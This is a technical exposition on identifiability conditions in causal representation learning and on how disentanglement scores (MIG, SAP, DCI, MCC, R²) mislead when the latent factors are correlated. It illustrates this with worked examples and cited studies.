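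Imperfect interventions may leave the factors ambiguous. Suppose height $c_1$ influences foot length $c_2$ through $c_2 = 0.8c_1 + 0.6v$, where $v$ is independent noise. An intervention that changes only the distribution of $v$ looks like a change to one variable whether the codes are $(c_1, c_2)$ or $(c_1, v)$. A perfect intervention on foot length removes the influence of height. The code $(c_2-0.8c_1)/0.6$, which equaled $v$ before the intervention, then becomes negatively correlated with height, so the intervention no longer looks like a change to one variable under the second pair of codes.

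The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues allow strong dependence and Gaussian factors, but all the dependence has to come from causal links among the factors. Age, for example, affects both height and foot length, so it would have to be included as a factor and receive its own interventions. The learner also has to know how many factors there are. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) removes this last requirement for the related problem of recovering the causal graph, and requires at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable.

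Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that data from interventions alone can never distinguish a factor from an invertible function of it, so the factor's units remain unknown. Yao and colleagues point out that an analyst therefore cannot estimate the average effect of a treatment if the treatment or the outcome is one of the recovered factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that measures of causal influence based on information theory, which do not depend on units, remain correct.

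### Paired observations and sparse mechanisms

Paired observations show the same case twice, with some factors unchanged. They carry more information than separate data sets from different experiments, which usually contain different individuals, but they are harder to obtain. One such pair is a comment and a rewritten version with the same topic but a different tone. Given that only one factor changed, a learner can reject the mixed encoder, because both of that encoder's codes change with the tone.

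Ahuja and colleagues summarise a theorem of this kind by Brehmer and colleagues (2022), which uses observations from before and after an intervention. The theorem shows that causally related factors with a smooth invertible generator can each be recovered up to an invertible function. Träuble and colleagues describe another approach, in which the learner knows how many factors differ within a pair of observations but not which ones. Earlier work had shown that this was enough on uncorrelated data. Neighbouring video frames can supply such pairs because few factors change between them. For attributes such as a person's sex or race, pairs may be impossible to collect.

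Data collected over time can also help if each factor depends on only a few others. Joshi and colleagues include a theorem on sparse mechanisms by Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) among those that permit dependent factors. Ahuja and colleagues describe the theorem as relying on sparse causal links.

Suppose one factor keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next and a second keeps 50%, apart from noise. Each factor depends only on its own past, so describing them separately takes two causal links. Their sum and difference each depend on the past values of both the sum and the difference, so describing the data with those takes four. A learning method that minimizes the number of links will select the separate factors. If both factors kept 90%, however, the sum and difference would also need only two links, and sparsity would not distinguish the two descriptions.

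### When every combination can occur

Factorised support requires neither labels nor interventions. The factors may be strongly correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible, as in the running example. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) propose this condition in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* as a replacement for the assumption that factors are independent. Wang and Jordan had separately reached the same principle in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*.

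Ahuja and colleagues prove that factorised support can identify the factors when the generator is a polynomial. The learner has then already recovered them up to an affine map, and only some affine maps keep the support factorised. Take two factors that each range from −1 to 1 and together fill the whole square, however unevenly. Leaving out constant shifts, the codes are

$$\hat z_1 = a z_1 + b z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = c z_1 + d z_2.$$

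Suppose both codes use $z_1$, with positive weights $a$ and $c$. The first code reaches its maximum, $|a|+|b|$, only when $z_1 = 1$. The second code reaches its minimum, $-|c|-|d|$, only when $z_1 = -1$. These can't both happen at once, so one corner of the rectangle spanned by the codes is empty and their support is not factorised. If $a$ and $c$ had opposite signs, a different corner would be empty. The same reasoning applies to $z_2$.

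If the codes' support is factorised, the codes therefore cannot share a factor. Each code must use at least one factor, because otherwise the map would not be invertible, so each code uses exactly one. A linear map that turns the square into a rectangle with sides parallel to the same axes can only reorder the factors, rescale them and change their signs. Adding constants shifts the rectangle but doesn't change the argument.

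Mixing the factors into the codes $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ turns the square into a diamond, which rules out some combinations of code values. The sum reaches 2 only when both factors are 1, and the difference is then 0, so the codes can never both equal 2.

Correlation does not affect this argument, because it changes only how often each part of the square occurs. With more than two factors, factorised support for every pair is enough. The theorem also requires each factor to have a limited range and to take values right up to both ends.

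Gaussian factors fail this requirement. Their support is the whole plane, and every invertible linear map takes the plane onto itself, so the support has no corners that could be used to detect the mixing.

Missing combinations can be worse, because a mixed solution may then satisfy the condition when the true factors do not. Suppose height and foot length, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, never differ by more than 0.2 and have a sum between −1.8 and 1.8. If every combination within those limits occurs, the support is a narrow strip along the diagonal. Height and foot length do not have factorised support, but their sum and difference do. A learner that looks for factorised support will therefore encode overall size (the sum) and contrast (the difference) instead of height and foot length.

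The restriction on the generator is also essential. The functions in the proof by Locatello and colleagues mix uniform factors while mapping their square onto itself, so the mixed codes also have factorised support. The mixed encoder in the running example shows the same problem for discrete factors. Its two codes take all four combinations of 0 and 1, just as toxicity and topic do. The theorem does not apply to this example because four separate points have no volume.

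Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on simulated factors without any interventions. The codes had MCCs between 0.91 and 0.99 when the factors were independent and uniform, and so had factorised support. The MCCs were between 0.59 and 0.73 when the factors came from causal models in which the support was not factorised. Some of that difference may come from the affine step, which worked less well in several of the causal simulations. In one of them, however, the affine step recovered 99% of the variance and the MCC was still only 0.66. The MCCs were high again when the factors were uniform but correlated, as the theorem predicts.

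Roth and colleagues turned the condition into a training penalty, which they add to a term that keeps the representation informative. For each pair of codes, they compute the penalty by taking every combination of the values in a batch of data and finding the one farthest from its nearest actual data point. If a batch consists of the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is one of the two farthest, at a distance of 0.71 from the nearest point. Their evidence for the penalty comes from trained models, and they do not claim that the penalty identifies the factors for every generator. They rely on the networks' architecture to favour the right solution.

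The condition is also easier to check on pairs of factors, because ten binary factors have 1,024 joint combinations but each pair has only four. A sample can still miss one of the four. If toxicity and topic matched in 99.9% of texts, with the exceptions split evenly between the other two combinations, a sample of 1,000 texts would have roughly a 61% chance of containing no toxic text about cooking. The support would still be factorised in the population, but the sample would not show this.

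### Matching the score to the theorem

The table summarises the recovery results whose conditions are set out above. "Smooth" means that both the generator and its inverse are smooth.

| Information available | Generator | Dependence allowed | Recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable with enough values | injective, with additive noise | any that disappears once the variable is known | order and a function of each factor; a linear mixture if only Gaussian means change |
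| One fixed-value data set per factor | polynomial | any, if the values fill a region with volume | order, scale and shift |
| Many fixed-value data sets per factor | smooth | any, if the other factors keep their full range at each fixed value | approximately, order and an invertible function of each factor |
| Two perfect interventions per factor, targets unknown | smooth | causal links among the factors, without hidden common causes | order and an invertible function of each factor, plus the causal graph |
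| Pairs from before and after an intervention | smooth | causal links among the factors | order and an invertible function of each factor |
| Factorised support | polynomial | any, if each factor has a limited range and all pairs of values can occur | order, scale and shift |

A score must test for the class of solutions in the last column, or it can reject a correct result and accept a wrong one. Joshi and colleagues show which class each common score tests for. MCC matches each factor with a single code. It tests for recovery up to order and scale when computed with linear correlations, and also accepts codes that are increasing or decreasing functions of a factor when computed with rank correlations. $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe can explain from the codes, tests only for affine recovery.

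Suppose a theorem guarantees that an encoder recovers each factor up to an invertible function, and the encoder returns $c + c^3$ for a standard Gaussian factor $c$. This recovery fully meets the guarantee, but the linear correlation between code and factor is only 0.85, while the rank correlation is 1.

A theorem may guarantee recovery only up to a linear mixture of the factors, as iVAE's does when only Gaussian means change. An encoder that rotates two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees meets this guarantee. Its $R^2$ is 1, but its MCC is 0.71 because each code mixes both factors. If the theorem guaranteed separate factors, this mixing would be a failure that $R^2$ alone could not detect.

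Yao and colleagues build this rule into their score. They use the theorem to list which factors each code should measure, then count how often the results of statistical tests on the data contradict that list. No such list exists for an ordinary VAE trained on unlabelled, correlated data. A high score for such a VAE is evidence about that trained model, but it does not ensure that training the model again would recover the same factors.

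## Computing and reading MIG, SAP and DCI

To test whether each factor has its own code, evaluators usually report the mutual information gap (MIG), separated attribute predictability (SAP), or disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Locatello and colleagues point out that all three condense a table relating every code to every factor, typically by comparing the largest entry in a row or column with the second largest. MIG and SAP fill the table one code at a time, while DCI trains a probe on all the codes together. This difference matters little when the factors are independent, but in the running example it determines whether the mixed encoder scores above or below the separate one.

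### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced MIG because earlier scores relied on classifiers whose settings affected the result. For each factor $Y_k$, the evaluator computes its mutual information with every code, subtracts the second-largest value from the largest, and divides by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average over the $K$ factors:

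$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(Z_{j(k)};Y_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)} I(Z_j;Y_k)}{H(Y_k)},$$

where $Z_{j(k)}$ is the code with the most information about $Y_k$. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the subtraction. First, rotating a representation spreads each factor over several codes, which brings the two largest values close together. Second, once one code captures a factor, another code that repeats it is unnecessary. Both reasons hold only if a code for one factor carries no information about another, which was true in their experiments because the factors were sampled independently. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, prove that MIG is high whenever each factor has its own code, but they assume that all the other codes carry almost no information about that factor, which fails when the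 factors are dependent.

Most codes are continuous, so the evaluator divides their range into bins and estimates the probabilities by counting the samples in each bin. Almudévar and Ortega use 20 bins. The estimate needs many samples, because even independent variables appear to share some information in a finite sample. With 1,000 samples and 20 bins for each variable, this spurious information is about 0.25 bits. Carbonneau and colleagues add that noise moves codes into neighbouring bins, which lowers the measured information, and that equal-width bins can give a perfect code a score below 1 if its relationship to the factor is strongly curved.

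The running example needs no bins because every variable is binary. Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit, so dividing by the entropy has no effect.

| Mutual information in bits, matched data | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code and toxicity | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Second code and toxicity | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| First code and topic | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Second code and topic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
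| **MIG** | **0.469** | **0.766** | **0** |

The mixed encoder gets the highest score, although neither of its codes represents topic, because the values for its second code are zero and so nothing is subtracted. The separate encoder has one full bit about each factor in the correct code, but the score subtracts 0.531 bits from each. On a balanced test set, the separate encoder scores 1, the mixed encoder 0.5 and the shortcut encoder 0, which is the correct order.

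The shortcut encoder scores 0 because its codes are duplicates, not because toxicity is missing. If its second code were a constant instead of a copy, its MIG on matched data would be 0.766, well above that of the separate encoder.

For any encoder that has one exact code per factor, the gap for factor $Y_k$ reduces to

$$1-\frac{\max_{l\neq k} I(Y_k;Y_l)}{H(Y_k)}.$$

The formula no longer contains the codes, so the MIG of a perfect encoder depends only on the test data. An evaluator can compute it from the labels before running any model. A trained encoder can score above this value on matched data only if some of its codes carry less information about the other factors than accurate codes would, so a higher score does not mean a better encoder.

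### Separated attribute predictability

SAP, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces mutual information with the success of a simple predictor. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe the procedure, the evaluator predicts each factor from each code alone. For a continuous factor the entry $S_{jk}$ is the $R^2$ of a linear regression. For a categorical one it is the balanced accuracy of a decision tree, which gives every class equal weight. Codes that hardly vary get an entry of 0. SAP is the average gap between the best and second-best codes:

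$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(S_{j(k)\,k}-\max_{j\neq j(k)}S_{jk}\Big).$$

In the running example, topic predicts toxicity with 90% accuracy, so the separate encoder has a gap of $1 - 0.9$ for each factor and a SAP of 0.10. The mixed encoder's second code predicts both factors at chance, so its gaps are $1-0.5$ for toxicity and $0.9-0.5$ for topic, which average to a SAP of 0.45. The shortcut encoder again scores 0. On balanced data, the separate, mixed and shortcut encoders score 0.50, 0.25 and 0.

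The separate encoder's SAP of 0.50 on balanced data is the highest possible there. A classifier given an uninformative code still predicts a binary factor correctly half the time, so the accuracy gap cannot exceed 0.5. The limit is 0.8 for a factor with five equally common values, so a SAP of 0.5 could be mediocre on such data.

The mixed encoder starts to score higher than the separate one at a lower correlation under SAP than under MIG. If toxicity and topic agree in a share $q$ of the texts, with both factors still balanced, SAP is $1-q$ for the separate encoder and $q/2$ for the mixed one. The mixed encoder therefore scores higher once $q$ exceeds two thirds, a linear correlation of only 0.33. Under MIG, this happens at an agreement of about 83%, or a correlation of 0.65.

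### Codes for a sum and a difference

The same reversal occurs with continuous factors and linear mixing. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) writes SAP for linear Gaussian models as a gap between squared correlations, which is easy to compute by hand. For example, height and foot length might be scaled to variance one and have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. If an encoder has one code for each, the squared correlation is 1 between a factor and its own code and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ between a factor and the other code, so the SAP is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$.

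Suppose instead that the codes are the sum and the difference of the two factors. Each factor's squared correlation is $(1+\rho)/2 = 0.9$ with the sum and $(1-\rho)/2 = 0.1$ with the difference, so the SAP is 0.8. This is more than twice the SAP of the separate codes, although both codes mix height and foot length in equal parts. For any positive correlation $\rho$, the separate codes score $1-\rho^2$ and the sum and difference score $\rho$, so the mixed pair scores higher when $\rho$ exceeds 0.618.

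When two factors are correlated, their sum captures what they share and predicts both well, while their difference captures the remainder and predicts neither well. A gap score is high when one code predicts a factor well and all the others predict it badly, but that one code can be the same for every factor. An encoder with one general-purpose code and several weak ones therefore scores well. A VAE with an independent prior also fits correlated data best with codes like these, so using SAP to choose among trained VAEs may reinforce the bias of the training objective.

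MIG is more robust when the factors take many values. Two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$ share $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$ bits, so the sum carries 1.66 bits about height, and foot length carries 0.74. An exact code for height carries all the information the bins can hold, which is 4.32 bits for 20 equally filled bins. The separate codes therefore have a MIG of at least 0.83, and the sum and difference have at most 0.38. With only two values per factor, as in the running example, an exact code can carry only slightly more information than a correlated one.

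Either score can also be low because the codes carry little information, a cause unrelated to mixing or correlation. Vu and colleagues show that in a linear Gaussian β-VAE with β above one, training drives the information in the codes towards zero, and MIG and SAP go to zero with it. Checking the largest entry in each column as well as the gap can reveal this problem. In the separate encoder, both largest entries are 1 bit, so a missing factor cannot explain the low MIG.

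### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, designed DCI to replace visual inspection, then the usual way of judging representations. They tested it on rendered images of a teapot whose five factors (two viewing angles and three colour values) were sampled independently.

The evaluator trains one probe per factor, and each probe can use all the codes. From the trained probe for factor $k$, the evaluator reads off an importance $R_{jk}$ for each code $j$. The disentanglement of a code depends on how its importance is distributed over the $K$ factors:

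$$P_{jk}=\frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{l}R_{jl}},\qquad D_j = 1+\sum_{k}P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk},\qquad D=\sum_j w_j D_j .$$

$D_j$ is 1 if the code matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The weight $w_j$ is the code's share of the total importance in the table, so unused codes don't affect the result. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns and is 1 for a factor that the probe predicts from a single code. Informativeness is the probe's prediction error, so lower is better in the original version. Some later implementations convert it into a score where higher is better.

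Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of probe, a lasso and a random forest. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and the importance of a code is the size of its weight. The random forest averages ten decision trees, and importance comes from how the trees split the data. The choice of probe can affect a comparison between models. An ordinary VAE had a disentanglement of 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the forest, while the leading model had 0.75 and 0.91. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend the forest because it can follow curved relations, but warn that computing DCI with it takes careful tuning, a lot of data and more computing time than any other score they tried.

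For the running example, suppose the probe is a decision tree that picks the most useful code at each split. A common measure of a code's importance is how much it reduces Gini impurity, which is the chance that two texts drawn from the same group have different labels. When the tree predicts topic from the mixed encoder's codes, the impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting on the first code produces two groups, each with 90% of its texts on one topic and an impurity of 0.18, so the reduction is 0.32. Splitting on the second code removes the remaining 0.18. The first code's share of the total reduction is therefore 0.64, and the second's is 0.36. To predict toxicity, the tree needs only the first code.

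| Mixed encoder, matched data | Importance for toxicity | Importance for topic | $D_j$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 1 | 0.64 | 0.035 | 0.82 |
| Second code | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.18 |

The weighted average is 0.21, or 0.29 if we measure the reduction with entropy instead of Gini impurity. The separate encoder scores 1 because each tree predicts its factor perfectly after one split on the right code. DCI therefore ranks the two encoders correctly on matched data, while MIG and SAP do not. The shortcut encoder scores 0 because whatever helps predict topic also helps predict toxicity.

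In the table, the second code gets a perfect $D_j$ of 1 even though it changes when either factor changes, while the pure toxicity code gets 0.035. This happens because the importances measure which codes help to predict a factor, not which factors change a code, and the toxicity code helps to predict both factors. An evaluator who used the individual $D_j$ values to find the faulty code would pick the wrong one.

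### Why a joint probe helps, and when it doesn't

A probe that uses all the codes together gives a code weight only for information that the other codes don't already supply. If height and foot length have separate codes, a linear probe can predict height perfectly from the height code. That code therefore gets all the weight, however strong the correlation, and the disentanglement is 1. If the codes are instead the sum and difference of height and foot length, the probe needs both codes to recover either factor. Each code then has equally large weights for the two factors, and the disentanglement is 0. SAP gave 0.36 for the separate codes and 0.8 for the sum and difference.

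With trees, this advantage depends on how many codes the forest considers at each split, which reports rarely mention. Many random forests consider only a random selection, which makes the trees more varied. Suppose the forest considers one randomly chosen code at each split. For the separate encoder, half the trees that predict toxicity then begin with the topic code. Because topic predicts toxicity well on matched data, this split lowers the impurity by 0.32, leaving only 0.18 for the toxicity code to remove. Averaged over the trees, the toxicity code has an importance of 0.68 for toxicity and the topic code has 0.32. The disentanglement of the separate encoder falls from 1 to 0.10. The mixed encoder also scores 0.10 with this forest, so the score no longer distinguishes the two encoders.

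On balanced data the restriction does no harm. A tree that splits first on the topic code gains nothing from that split, so all the importance still goes to the toxicity code. The separate encoder scores 1 with either kind of tree. The mixed encoder scores 0.31 if the forest breaks ties at random and the evaluator averages the importances over many trees. A single tree could give a score of 0 or 1, depending on which code it tried first.

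### The FactorVAE score and modularity

To compute the FactorVAE score, an evaluator fixes one factor, collects a batch of examples that share its value, and finds the code that varies least relative to its variation in the full data. After repeating this over many batches, the evaluator trains a majority-vote classifier to predict the fixed factor from the identity of that code, and the classifier's accuracy is the score. On matched data in the running example, the separate encoder scores 1 and the other two score 0.5, which is chance level. This order is correct, but the score depends only on which code varies least, not on how much less it varies. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built three codes that each mixed three independent Gaussian factors with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score was still 1. The modularity score uses the mutual information between each code and each factor.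 For each code, it squares the information about every factor except the best-matched one, averages these squares, divides by the square of the information about the best-matched factor, and subtracts the result from 1. It gives $1-0.531^2 = 0.72$ for the separate encoder and 0.72 for the shortcut. The mixed encoder's first code also gets 0.72, and its second code's score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. On balanced data every defined value rises to 1, so the modularity score does not distinguish the three encoders on either test set.

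### Tests on encoders built by hand

Two groups have tested these scores on larger artificial encoders. Joshi and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of Gaussian factors in which every pair had the same correlation. Their perfect encoder only rescaled each factor. With five or more factors, its MIG fell from about 0.8 at zero correlation to about 0.2 at 0.99. A fall of this kind follows from the formula for perfect encoders, because at 0.99 any two factors share 2.83 bits, and a factor cut into 20 bins has at most 4.32 bits of entropy. The starting value of 0.8 instead of 1 is a separate defect, and the spurious information in small samples probably contributes to it.

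Almudévar and Ortega used four factors with five values each and 5,000 samples. One parameter set how strongly the factors depended on each other, and another set how much each code mixed in factors it was not meant to represent. At the strongest dependence, MIG, SAP, the FactorVAE score and modularity never reached their maximum, even without mixing. All four factors are identical there, and so are the four codes, so there is no gap to measure. SAP also stayed below 1 for a perfect encoder on independent factors. If the entries are accuracies, this is because SAP cannot exceed 0.8 with five classes.

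Findings on DCI differ depending on whether mixing or dependence among the factors is varied. Joshi and colleagues report that disentanglement falls to nearly zero under moderate mixing. When they held the mixing fixed and varied the correlation among ten factors, DCI was steadier than the correlation-based scores they compared it with. Almudévar and Ortega also report that disentanglement and completeness hardly change with dependence.

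Much of the abruptness comes from how they introduced the mixing. Their mixed encoders multiply the factors by a matrix built from random rotations, and "moderate" refers to the matrix's condition number, the ratio between its strongest and weakest stretching. Even if the stretching is mild, a random rotation of ten factors puts some of every factor into every code. Almudévar and Ortega instead increased the share of the other factors gradually, from none to an equal mixture.

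The type of factor and the probe probably matter too. A tree can reproduce a five-valued factor exactly with a few splits on the right code, but a Gaussian factor takes many splits, and some may fall on a correlated code that is nearly as good. This would fit Joshi and colleagues' observation that their tree-based DCI does respond to correlation when there are few factors. They describe both lasso and boosted trees as probes for DCI, and the calculations above show how much two probes can differ on the same codes.

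Joshi and colleagues consider this steadiness a merit, while Almudévar and Ortega, who have different requirements for a score, consider it a fault. Steadiness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since in Almudévar and Ortega's test DCI was below 1 for a perfect encoder even when the factors were independent.

### Tied factors, missing factors and spare codes

A perfect encoder's DCI score does drop when one factor determines another, as temperature determines resistance in the circuit. Joshi and colleagues prove this for a nonlinear probe and an encoder with one exact code per factor. Either code then predicts both factors. If one factor is the cube of the other, a tree cannot distinguish their codes, because every split on one has an equivalent split on the other. If the tree divides the credit evenly between the two codes, disentanglement is 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with twenty. Joshi and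 colleagues also saw the drop shrink as the number of factors grew, but it did not disappear, and more samples did not remove it.

A linear probe avoids the dip in the same example because each factor is an exact multiple of its own code, so the probe doesn't need the other code. This has been attributed to a Gaussian factor being uncorrelated with its cube, but their correlation is 0.77. An evaluator who suspects a deterministic link can therefore compute DCI with both linear and tree-based probes. If only the tree-based value is low, the cause may be the link rather than the encoder.

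Extra codes can raise the score of a bad encoder. When Joshi and colleagues mixed five independent factors linearly into a growing number of codes, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Among the fifty random mixtures in the latter case, a few will lie close to a single factor, and the probe can rely on those. Even random codes can score above zero. Carbonneau and colleagues obtained more than 0.3 for disentanglement and completeness on such codes with a lasso probe, because the penalty left a few accidental weights nonzero. Running the same probe on an equal number of random codes gives a baseline for the encoder's score.

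The weighting does not penalize an encoder for missing factors. Joshi and colleagues prove that if an encoder represents some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows. No code is important for a dropped factor, so that factor has no weight in either average. In one of their experiments, however, disentanglement declined steadily as they removed factors, probably because common software rescales the importances for each factor to add up to 1. A probe that has learned nothing then still contributes a full share of importance, which comes from chance splits.

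Informativeness is the part of DCI that drops when a factor is missing from the codes, and it should be reported separately for each factor. Correlation can hide a missing factor in this score too, because the shortcut encoder's codes still predict toxicity for most texts on matched data. Balanced data reveal the missing factor, but they also raise the same encoder's disentanglement score from 0 to 1.

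## Computing and reading MCC and R²

Researchers seldom use MIG, SAP or DCI to test whether an encoder recovers the factors that a theorem guarantees. Joshi and colleagues searched for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA at major machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. Several used no standard score. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where the theory covers individual factors and R² where it covers factors only as a group.

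### Two ways to compare codes with factors

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces MCC to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, and *ICE-BeeM* (2020) sets out the steps. The evaluator computes the correlation between every factor and every code, ignores the signs, finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, and averages over the $K$ factors:

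$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathrm{corr}(Y_k,Z_{\pi(k)})\big|.$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a different code to each factor. For $R^2$, the evaluator trains a probe to predict each factor from all the codes. The evaluator then computes $R^2$ on held-out data as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the factor's variance, and usually reports the average over factors.

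In the running example, the factors have a correlation of 0.8 on matched data and 0 on balanced data.

| Score | Test data | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | matched | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MCC | balanced | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R², linear probe | matched | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| R², linear probe | balanced | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R², decision tree | matched | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| R², decision tree | balanced | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

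MCC and R² both give the separate encoder full marks on either test set, which MIG and SAP did not. On matched data, however, MCC ranks the shortcut encoder above the mixed encoder, even though the mixed encoder keeps more information. The shortcut encoder scores 0.9 because its spare copy of topic has a correlation of 0.8 with toxicity, while the mixed encoder scores only 0.5 because its second code has no correlation with either factor. A tree can recover topic from the mixed encoder's two codes, so R² rises to 1 and doesn't reveal the mixing.

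The one-to-one rule in MCC is easy to leave out by mistake in an implementation. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) defines MCC by taking the best factor for each code, so two codes can match the same factor, and the shortcut encoder scores 1 on any data.

MCC and R² are also on different scales, since MCC averages correlations and R² averages squared correlations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* gives the ordering MCC ≤ R ≤ R², but R² ≤ R for values between 0 and 1. The same encoder can have an MCC of 0.9 and an R² of 0.82, as the shortcut shows.

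### How correlation changes MCC

Joshi and colleagues derive the effect of correlation for linear mixtures. Suppose height $c_1$ and foot length $c_2$ have variance one and correlation $\rho$, and an encoder returns $c_1+\varepsilon c_2$ and $\varepsilon c_1+c_2$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The covariance between height and the first code is $1+\varepsilon\rho$, and the variance of that code is $1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho$. Their correlation is therefore

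$$r(\rho)=\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

Foot length has the same correlation with the second code. Swapping the codes would replace the numerator with $\varepsilon+\rho$, which is never larger in size, so the MCC is $r(\rho)$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ it takes these values:

| Correlation between the factors | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
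| MCC of the same encoder | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.894 | 0.945 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

A little algebra shows where the rise comes from:

$$1-r^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\rho^2)}{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}.$$

The numerator is the variance in the first code that comes from the part of foot length that height does not predict. Only this part lowers the correlation, and it goes to 0 as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1, so MCC approaches 1 in both cases. The minimum is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, at $\rho=-\varepsilon$. Yao and colleagues state that such mixtures reach an MCC of 1 when the factors are causally related, but by this formula they reach it only in the limit.

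In Joshi and colleagues' tests with randomly mixed factors, MCC reached 0.97, and the bias grew with the number of factors. They conclude that MCC approaches 1 for an entangled encoder at extreme correlations, which is true of most mixtures but not all. If the codes are the sum and the difference of height and foot length, then as the two factors become more correlated, the sum's correlation with each factor rises towards 1 while the difference's falls towards 0. MCC falls from 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated to 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8, and approaches 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. A VAE with an independent prior may well learn such codes, so MCC can understate or overstate the effect of correlated data on an encoder.

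An encoder that returns the sum of height and foot length twice has lost the difference between them. Yet at a correlation of 0.8 its MCC is $\sqrt{(1+0.8)/2}=0.95$, well above the 0.63 of the encoder that kept all the information.

The inflation matters most for high scores. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested recovery methods on a light tunnel, an optical device with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The factors were the device's five settings, which the researchers drew from a causal model that made them dependent. One method had an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images of the tunnel and 0.285 on real ones. The score on real images is plainly a failure, but the score on simulated images is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the dependence between the settings.

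### Is R² the better choice?

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² in their checklist when factors are correlated. R² has the advantage of being more stable than MCC. For example, separate codes for height and foot length have an R² of 1 at every correlation except ±1, and so do codes for their sum and difference.

R² alone cannot detect such mixing, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports R² alongside MCC and DCI. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024) predicted that most of its models would recover the factors only up to a linear mixture, and their MCC was indeed imperfect. The exception was a model given the true dynamics of a simulated system. The theory predicted that this model would separate the factors, and its MCC was close to 100%.

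When an encoder loses information, its R² depends on how correlated the factors are. If it drops one factor but keeps another whose correlation with it is $\rho$, a linear probe still explains a share $\rho^2$ of the missing factor's variance. The shortcut encoder's R² therefore rises from 0.5 on balanced data to 0.82 on matched data. The effect grows with the number of factors. If ten factors all have pairwise correlations of 0.8 and the encoder keeps only one, the average R² is $(1+9\times0.64)/10=0.68$, compared with 0.1 for independent factors.

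Joshi and colleagues saw the same rise when they dropped correlated factors from an encoder. They require that a score not depend on the correlation, whatever the encoder, and they list R² as meeting this requirement. But R² meets it only for encoders from which the probe can recover all the factors.

A simulation by Yao and colleagues shows that R² can mislead even when the evaluator checks each factor separately. They trained a code to represent only the first of three dependent factors, then degraded a copy of it by mixing in the other two.

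| R² for predicting | First factor (intended) | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good code | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Spoiled code | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The good code predicts the other factors because the first factor is correlated with them. The spoiled code predicts them less well, presumably because the added terms partly cancelled that correlation. An evaluator who took low values in the last two columns as a sign of separation would choose the spoiled code.

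*CITRIS* (2022), a method for video with known interventions, uses R² in a way that reveals mixing. It trains a probe to predict every factor from only the codes assigned to one factor, then reports two averages. The first, "diag", is the R² for the assigned factor and should be 1. The second, "sep", is the highest R² for any other factor and should be 0. On balanced data the separate encoder scores 1 and 0, the mixed encoder 0.5 and 0, and the shortcut encoder 0.5 and 0.5, so the two scores together distinguish all three. On matched data even the separate encoder has a "sep" of 0.64. When Gamella and colleagues ran CITRIS on the light tunnel, they followed the original evaluation and computed both scores on test data with independently drawn settings. They got a "diag" of 0.09 and a "sep" of 0.62, and correlation between the factors cannot explain this failure.

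### When the numbers of codes and factors differ

When there are fewer codes than factors, some factors have no match. Joshi and colleagues' version of MCC averages only over matched pairs, so an encoder that kept one factor out of ten still scored 1. Counting each unmatched factor as zero would give 0.1. R² falls roughly in proportion to the number of missing factors when the factors are independent.

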